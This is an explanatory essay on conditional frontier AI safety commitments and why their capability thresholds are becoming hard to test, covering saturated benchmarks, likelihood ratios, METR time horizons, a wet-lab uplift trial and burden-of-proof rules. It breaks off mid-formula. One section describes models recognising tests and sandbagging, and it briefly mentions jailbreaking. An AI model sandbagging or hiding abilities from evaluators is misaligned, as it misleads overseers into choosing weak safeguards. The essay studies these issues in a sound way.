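# Safety commitments whose trigger can no longer be cleanly tested

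## Conditional safety commitments and what they need in order to work

A conditional safety commitment is a promise of the form "if X is true of an AI model, we will do Y". Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made such promises about abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as the ability to coach someone through making a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, the company promises to add protections or hold the model back until they are ready. A company's published set of these promises is usually called a frontier safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Most of the promises were voluntary at first, but a California law, Senate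 Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds.

The promise is only useful if someone can find out whether X is true. In February 2026, after more than two years under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was still unsure whether they had passed it.

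### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it for a general audience in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. He calls it an "if-then commitment", and his main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

The "if" part is the trigger condition. Karnofsky's novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. The condition is met if the model's advice would give such a person a substantial chance, say better than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A trigger condition stated as a level of ability is a capability threshold. Karnofsky also calls it a tripwire.

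The response has two parts because there are two ways to get the advice. A user can "jailbreak" the model by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets around its training to refuse. A thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and then train the refusals away. So the developer promises to offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and to store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. These safeguards are demanding, and when Karnofsky wrote, no one knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse nearly everything else.

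The test stands in for the condition. The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to build and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the AI over chat to learn where novices most need help, then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The simplest and cheapest option is a set of questions about chemistry or biology, and most tests in use in 2024 were of this kind.

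Answering a question set is much easier than carrying out the weapon project, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose a company writes 100 questions about handling viruses, on which specialists average 60. A model that scores 25 is very unlikely to be a competent adviser, so the company can say with some confidence that the trigger condition is false. If the next model scores 92, it may be the adviser the company feared, or it may be useless to a novice whose cultures keep dying for reasons that only show at the bench. The condition is either true or false of this model, and the promise is in force either way, but nobody can tell from the score whether the promise applies. Anthropic described its real models in similar terms in 2026. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that risk was low, but the results did not establish that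 it was high.

A test can also misjudge whether a model meets the condition. The model can do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it memorised similar questions from the web. A follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a whole safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Even passing that test under controlled conditions would not prove that the model would raise the risk in the real world.

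Someone also has to decide what the results mean. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's first policy appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to see that the company carried out its commitments, and required the board to approve changes to the policy. In both cases, the company that would bear the burden of the safeguards makes the final judgement, which matters mainly when the results are unclear.

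The last part is a pair of deadlines, one for running the test and one for having the safeguards ready. Anthropic (2023) undertook to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. It intended the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase before the real danger, so a model that narrowly passed one test could grow at most fourfold before the next and would still be below the sixfold mark. But this works only if someone can measure the buffer between the test's threshold and the danger. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

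### Why the promises are conditional

A company worried about its models giving weapons advice could instead make an unconditional promise, either to protect every model to the highest standard from today or to build nothing more powerful. Either would be expensive immediately, with very little benefit for a model that can barely answer chemistry questions. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, illustrates the scale in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) by recounting a conversation about a company of 30 people that might have to halt its research and put the whole team on security. A conditional promise postpones such measures until a model is dangerous enough to justify them.

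Agreement is also easier before dangerous abilities appear, because people can support the promise without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. People who expect these abilities soon can support it because they expect it to produce safeguards soon, while people who expect them in the distant future, or never, can support it because they expect it to require little beyond testing. Painter says that once leaders see that missing safeguards could delay the next model, they hire for safety and security work that they would otherwise treat as secondary. Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

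This bargain is weak because it relies on a test to settle what the two sides could not settle by argument. If the test is inconclusive, they are back to disagreeing, now with a finished model waiting for release. The idea's promoters partly anticipated this. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out dangerous abilities completely, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. By early 2025, Painter was warning that, for almost every threat, it was becoming harder to argue that a model was safe because it was not capable enough.

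### How three companies set their thresholds

Anthropic published the first of the three policies in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would move to level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it achieved a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks that it would need to survive and copy itself without human help. The misuse condition is close to the feared harm but hard to measure. Anthropic made the autonomy condition easy to measure by in effect writing a test score into it, though that score may or may not reflect the danger. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test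 had been too cautious. If the test was too cautious, the company would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a version marked "Beta", which set out how it would track and forecast catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories. The April 2025 revision uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from changing as AI tools spread. A model is Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. High models require safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also require them during development. OpenAI was preparing another version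 in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". To set them, the company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe damage, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.0 of its framework, the version METR covers, has levels for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. An early version did not fix which safeguards applied at each level. If a model reached a warning score before the safeguards were ready, that version let the company either put the model on hold or adopt additional protocols, including more precise tests. An unclear result could therefore lead to more testing instead of a safeguard.

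At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to adopt policies of this kind. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to assess whether its models had breached them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model. Of the twelve policies METR surveyed, only nine contain capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development.

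### Untestable, broken, repealed or not met

A company that has not applied its strongest safeguards may be in any of several situations, which critics and defenders of these policies often fail to distinguish.

In the simplest case, the condition is false and the company knows it. In 2023 Anthropic reported that a model similar to Claude 2 was "strictly below" level 3, based on evaluations of biological risk and the model's ability to act autonomously. Anthropic therefore kept its promise even though it took no further action.

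A company breaks a promise only if the promise clearly applied and the company did not keep it. For example, Anthropic reported in an October 2024 review of its own record that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The company judged the added risk to be minimal, which seems fair, and anyone with the dates could check the breach.

A company repeals a promise by changing the text, usually in the open. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot commit to the full set of recommended safeguards on its own. OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule against releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions.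 But the old rule applied to a model's score after safeguards, so part of the change was in how OpenAI rated models. The clearer loosening, according to Fortune, was that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

An untestable trigger differs from all of these because the text stands and the company may be acting in good faith, but the evidence does not show whether the duty has arisen. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Penalties and outside audits can deter a broken promise, and a law can make repeal harder, but none of them can establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. One of these situations can also lead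 to another over time, since Anthropic gave the ambiguity of its thresholds as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

### Four possible outcomes

The condition is true or false, and the company responds or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The company applies the safeguards | The company does not apply them |
|---|---|---|
| **The condition is true** | Correct trigger | Missed trigger |
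| **The condition is false** | False trigger | Correct inaction |

OpenAI's model Astra is a recent case of a correct trigger. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI gathered more evidence, and on September 1, less than four weeks later, its *Path to Astra* reported that the model did meet the threshold and required stronger safeguards. The 2023 finding on the model similar to Claude 2 correctly led to no action.

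A false trigger wastes money and keeps useful tools from harmless users, such as biologists whose ordinary questions a filter blocks. A missed trigger can do far more damage, partly because people set thresholds around severe threats. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Anthropic's first policy provided for one kind of missed trigger, in which the company discovers that a model already on sale is more capable than the tests had shown. The company would then stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers.

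Outsiders can usually see whether a company has applied safeguards, which tells them its column in the table. To know the row, which is whether the safeguards are required, they depend on the test. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that they were required. The trigger was either correct or false, and Anthropic could not tell which from the tests it had. A company that holds back on equally thin evidence has either missed a trigger or been right to do nothing, and an attack may be the first sign that it missed one.

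## How a test stops telling safe from dangerous

A test result is informative only if it would probably have been different if the truth were different. A test's sensitivity and false-positive rate describe this. Sensitivity is the share of models with the dangerous capability that test positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of models without the capability that test positive. For AI models, a positive result usually means a score above a threshold the testers set in advance.

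Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is how many times more often a model with the capability produces that result than a model without it. For a negative result, the ratio is one minus the sensitivity, divided by one minus the false-positive rate. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

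A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the better the test tells safe from dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could coach a novice through building a biological weapon, and it has a test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability. Of those, 180 would test positive, as would 80 of the 800 that lack it. A positive result raises the chance to 180 in 260, or about 69%. Of the 740 models that test negative, only 20 would have the capability, so a negative result lowers the chance to about 2.7%.

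Now suppose the test has saturated, so that almost every new model scores near the top. Its sensitivity is 98%, but its false-positive rate is 95%. Of the 1,000 models, 956 test positive, and 196 of those, or about 20.5%, have the capability. The company has learned almost nothing, since it started at 20%. Ten such tests would raise the figure to only about 25% even if their errors were independent, which is unlikely when all ten cover the same subject.

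People who disagreed before a saturated test will still disagree after it. A sceptic who started at 5% ends just above 5%, and a pessimist who started at 60% ends just below 61%. A negative result on the better test would have brought the sceptic to under 1% and the pessimist to about 14%. Whether any of these figures is low enough to release a model depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which no test can determine.

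### Easy tests and hard tests

The 100 virology questions in the earlier example are an easy test. The test has high sensitivity and a high false-positive rate, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A very hard test, such as guiding an amateur through a whole laboratory project, has the opposite pattern. The rates below are illustrative, and all four rows start from a 20% chance.

| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Chance after a positive | Chance after a negative |
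|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Easy | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Saturated | 98% | 95% | 20.5% | 9% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

The easy test works very well as long as models fail it. A company could use it for years, at very little cost, to show that its models were safe. But both error rates depend on the models as well as on the questions. As models without the dangerous capability get better at answering biology questions, the false-positive rate rises from 50% towards 95%, and the easy test becomes the saturated one even though its questions haven't changed. A negative result would still be some evidence that a model was safe, but only 44 of the 1,000 models would produce one.

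In practice, nobody knows the true error rates. A hospital can check a blood test against patients whose disease later became obvious. But AI developers have no collection of models known to be able or unable to help someone cause a catastrophe, so they have to estimate the rates by argument.

### Ceiling effects

Biology tests reached their ceiling early. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental protocols and troubleshooting. Tests of the ability to do AI research followed. The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the company's plan for this risk as developing new assessment methods, "especially as current methods saturate".

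A test's ceiling hides differences between models, and scores just below it are also hard to interpret. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, because no scale exists on which each extra point means the same improvement. A rise from 85 to 92 on a virology test shows that the newer model is better at the test, but not how much of the remaining distance to the dangerous capability it has covered.

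Models with high test scores can also do poorly on real work, which is direct evidence of a high false-positive rate. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its own index of benchmark results. In November 2026, OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had actually assigned them than on the easier, checkable tasks METR had been using.

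The investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between models' performance on tests and on real work, using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Naam looked for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For real work, Naam got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly five and eleven hours, which is 33 and 41 times longer. The exact multiples deserve little weight because they come from one person's calculation across quite different sets of tasks. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a company whose trigger condition concerns real work and whose test consists of checkable tasks.

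### Wide error bars near the limit of a task set

METR measures a model's ability mainly by its "time horizon". METR gives the model a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. If it completes nearly everything, that point lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends mostly on a handful of results on the longest tasks. To measure longer time horizons, METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This briefly tightened the estimates for recent models.

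Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated again by early March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months or so, as METR's chart suggested. If a company had promised to act at 24 hours, its best estimate would be half the threshold, but it could not rule out a true value nearly three times the threshold.

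The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it takes the method for granted:

- A March note by METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%. It also suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about a fifth higher, though anything from no change to a 50% increase was hard to exclude.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely get harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.
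- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. That helps forecasters more than it helps a company with a conditional commitment, which has to decide whether a particular model is above or below the threshold that triggers its commitment.

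METR responded by building a new suite of less tidy tasks, including some that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal's account, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

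Models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's old suite could measure. The longer tasks in the new suite leave some room to measure more capable models, but the results are less certain. The human completion times were well measured in the old suite, while those in the new one are mostly estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

The update also tested judgement, which matters more for automating research than completing well-specified coding tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are far from saturated, so they can still distinguish between models, but that may not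 last long. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now reached "borderline above the bar". There are also only a few such tasks, and a human has to grade each one. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### Conditions too vague to measure

More tasks and better statistics cannot help if nobody has settled what counts as meeting the condition. A test's sensitivity is the share of positive results among models that meet the condition, so it has no definite value without agreement on which models those are.

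Many misuse thresholds refer to "substantial" or "meaningful" help for novices, but Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much help that is. If an AI model raises a novice's success rate on a difficult laboratory task from 10% to 14%, one reader will see a 40% increase in a catastrophic risk and another will see an increase of four percentage points. They could disagree about whether the company has to act even if they both accept every number in the study.

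A numerical threshold can be vague too. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI research that is met when progress in capabilities runs at twice its previous highest sustained rate and AI is a plausible cause. To apply it, someone has to measure how fast "progress" is and then estimate how fast the company would have moved without its own models. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it already.

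Cotra was working from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigators had unusually deep access to the company, but they wrote that much of the evidence that they saw and that Anthropic then redacted still had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Changes in how people work can also make a clear measure vague. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up programmers by timing them on tasks with and without it. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. A programmer who supervises four agents may take longer on each task but still finish more in a day.

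### Recognised tests and weak elicitation

The problem discussed so far is false positives. Two other problems make a test less sensitive, so it can classify a dangerous model as safe.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a model that recognises a test of its hacking ability and does badly on purpose, leading the developer to choose security that is too weak. The paper adds that extra training might force a model to reveal its abilities where humans can supply examples of good performance, but not where its abilities exceed those of any human.

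By 2026 developers were treating this as a practical question. In its February report, Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise when it was being evaluated, and whether sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could have distorted the results. It concluded that the model was not capable enough of deception to invalidate the evidence. That conclusion is itself a capability assessment, and it rests partly on tests of the same model.

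Weak elicitation can produce the same low score without any deception. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several. A company relying on the first result would have badly underestimated what a model it already had could do.

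In the worked example, suppose that a third of the capable models that would otherwise test positive on the good test do not, either because they hold back or because the testers prompt them poorly. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. A negative result now leaves a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, nearly four times the 2.7% that the company believes. The company could not detect this mistake from the score.

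### The wet-lab trial and the models that overtook it

If question sets are too easy, the obvious remedy is to watch novices work in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues did this between June and August 2025, in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

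The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

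The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

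The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers devised a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

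*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect among novices who worked on sets of biology questions at a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. A company that relied on this study would see a large effect on novices, while one that relied on the laboratory trial would see a small effect or none.

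But the trial was also a weak test. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but few participants did. They calculated afterwards that the trial's sensitivity, its chance of detecting a real effect, was only 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled the odds, the trial's negative result should lower that estimate only to about 14%, assuming the usual 5% false-positive rate. The same starting estimate for a tripling should fall to about 7%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but not against a moderate one.

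The study also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one continuous project. But the participants may have used the models badly. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although judging the health of cells by eye was part of the work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone with more practice might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

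The models kept changing during the trial. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. When the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6, and by November the leading models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Another trial of the same size would face the same delay. Even METR's much quicker evaluations can lag behind releases, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR sometimes skips a model because its capacity is limited.

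The delay matters mostly for negative results. If the trial had found that mid-2025 models made novices far more successful, the finding would very probably hold for later and stronger models too. A finding of little or no effect applies to the models tested and becomes weaker evidence about current models with each new release. A company needs negative results to show that its safeguards are unnecessary, so slow studies are least useful for that purpose.

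### Whether a test can set an upper limit on ability

Some critics doubted from the start that any test could rule out a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, set out the argument in December 2024. A test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that completes a task is certainly able to do it. When a model fails, nobody can tell whether it lacks the ability or the testers failed to draw it out, because there is no principled way to check that they drew out as much as possible. The model may later succeed with more training or new tools, and a model that falls just short on every part of a task may learn what it is missing from the material it is working with.

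They also doubted that milder abilities would appear early enough to serve as a warning. A safety buffer like the one in Anthropic's first policy works only if a detectable "precursor" ability appears well before the dangerous one. The two might instead appear together, for example because one improvement in training produced both.

Barnett and Thiergart conceded that, for misuse, evaluators need only find more of a model's abilities than an attacker could, rather than all of them. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task. This works only if attackers cannot steal the weights and do the same. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of the time fell far short of finding more than an attacker could. For a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, they thought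 evaluators had no such advantage, since the model might be better at using its abilities than any tester.

Later work supports a weaker version of this argument. The wet-lab trial produced an upper bound of a kind, since its pooled analysis made an average effect above 2.6-fold unlikely. But that bound covers only the novices and models in the trial, and the way those novices used the models. It doesn't limit what other people might do with the same models or with better tools, which was Barnett and Thiergart's point.

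When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it extrapolated the trend in capabilities instead of relying on a single failed test. This let it bound the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. METR had used the same approach for the earlier GPT-5 and judged that further incremental development was very unlikely to reach even the precursors of automated AI research or of models surviving on their own, unless the trend broke sharply. Barnett and Thiergart's argument seems to leave little room for such an upper bound. The bound is useful, but it holds only for a limited time and only if the trend continues.

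Even people who study trends closely can misjudge them. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative, and in November METR was reporting horizons of about a working week, though on a different set of tasks. An error of that size could use up the whole margin for a company whose models were already close to its threshold, though it would not matter if they were far below it.

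The claim that tests cannot establish upper bounds is therefore correct only if "establish" means "prove", because tests can still provide good evidence for them. In the worked example, a negative result on the good test lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 2.7%. Barnett and Thiergart showed that the 90% sensitivity behind that figure is an assumption about elicitation. If the true sensitivity were 50%, the same negative result would leave a 12% chance of danger. Strong elicitation makes the 2.7% figure more credible but cannot guarantee it.

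They mainly argued that a model's failure on a test proves little. Two years later, companies have fewer such failures to cite as evidence of safety, because their models pass most of the tests that are easy to run. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 could not help a well-resourced team make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

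## Who has to prove what when the evidence settles nothing

A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold still has to release the model or hold it back. Courts face the same problem when the evidence is evenly balanced, and they resolve it with rules set in advance.

These rules can decide a case, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows. Brian Schaffer's parents thought their county's education plan for his learning disabilities was inadequate, so they sent him to a private school and asked the county to pay. A judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had to prove their case, and ruled for the county. A federal court then held that the county had to prove its plan was adequate. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they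 were the side asking for relief.

### Burden and standard

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence settles nothing. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, suggests treating the standard as defining a zone where a dispute is too close to call, and the burden as the rule for deciding cases in that zone.

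According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, some legal theorists read the usual civil standard of proof as a probability above 50% and "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability above, say, 95%. With a 50% standard, the burden of proof rarely matters, because it decides the outcome only when the probability is exactly 50%. With a 95% standard, it decides the outcome whenever the probability is between 5% and 95%. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, for example, the company can release it without safeguards when critics must prove danger to a 95% standard, but not when the company must prove safety to the same standard.

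### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Statisticians face the same choice when they design a study. A researcher running a significance test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the data would be surprising if it were true. *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays* (Hothorn, 2014) distinguishes two ways of testing whether a substance is harmful. In a proof of hazard, the null hypothesis is that the substance is harmless, while in a proof of safety, it is that the substance does at least a stated amount of harm.

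A proof of hazard directly limits only false alarms, usually to 5%, while its rate of missed dangers depends on the size of the study. A proof of safety directly limits only missed dangers. Hothorn argues that toxicologists mostly use proofs of hazard and so control the less important error.

Equivalence testing is the formal version of a proof of safety. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the largest harm that would be tolerable and an acceptable chance of wrongly passing something that does that much harm. The researcher then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true harm and declares the substance safe only if that limit is below the tolerable level. (Strictly, this one-sided form is a non-inferiority test.)

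Proof of hazard and proof of safety can give opposite verdicts on the same data. In the wet-lab trial, the 95% interval for the success rate with AI ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Under proof of hazard, the models count as safe, because an interval that includes 1 does not show that they help. Under proof of safety, they would not count as safe if a regulator set the limit at a doubling of the success rate, because the interval extends past 2.

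The standard of proof also matters. Using the top of a 95% interval means accepting a 2.5% chance of passing a model exactly at the limit. If the regulator would accept a 20% chance, the top of the interval falls to roughly 1.3, and the trial rules out a doubling for the novices and models it studied.

European pesticide regulators have begun to move from proof of hazard to proof of safety. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Manufacturers used to compare treated and untreated honeybee colonies in field studies, and people often took the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety. But the studies were too small to show this. Of 63 studies on neonicotinoid insecticides, none had enough statistical power to detect a 7% loss of colony size, and fewer than 27% had enough to detect a loss of more than 35%. This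 may be part of the reason several pesticides passed and later proved harmful to pollinators.

In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority advised pesticide manufacturers to run studies large enough to detect a 7% loss in honeybee colony size, but member states did not support the guidance. In 2023 it instead reversed the starting assumption, so a pesticide now counts as high risk unless its manufacturer shows that the loss is below 10%. The test may have at most a 20% chance of wrongly passing a pesticide that causes a 10% loss. The 2023 guidance is still non-binding.

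This reversal applies to a pesticide only after simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk. The authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* cites that failure to justify assuming harm. An AI company could likewise assume that a model is dangerous only after easy tests have failed to show that it is safe.

Proving safety takes little evidence when the true harm is far below the limit, and much more when it is close. In simulations by Wintermantel and colleagues, a manufacturer who wanted an 80% chance of clearing a pesticide needed about nine sites per group if it was harmless, but about 34 if it shrank colonies by 5%. Adjusting for the colonies' initial size reduced these numbers to six or seven and about 25. AI companies probably face a similar problem. A question set could be enough to clear a weak model, but clearing one just below the threshold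 would take far better evidence.

### A cut-off based on costs

Some philosophers of science reject both methods as models for regulation. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessors mainly estimate how large a risk is, and that sorting things into safe and unsafe is outdated. But a company with an estimate still has to decide whether to act on it. Decision theory offers a rule based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

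Let *p* be the probability that the trigger condition is true. Responding is a mistake only if the condition is false, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false trigger. Failing to respond is a mistake only if the condition is true, so its expected cost is *p* × C_missed. The company should respond when

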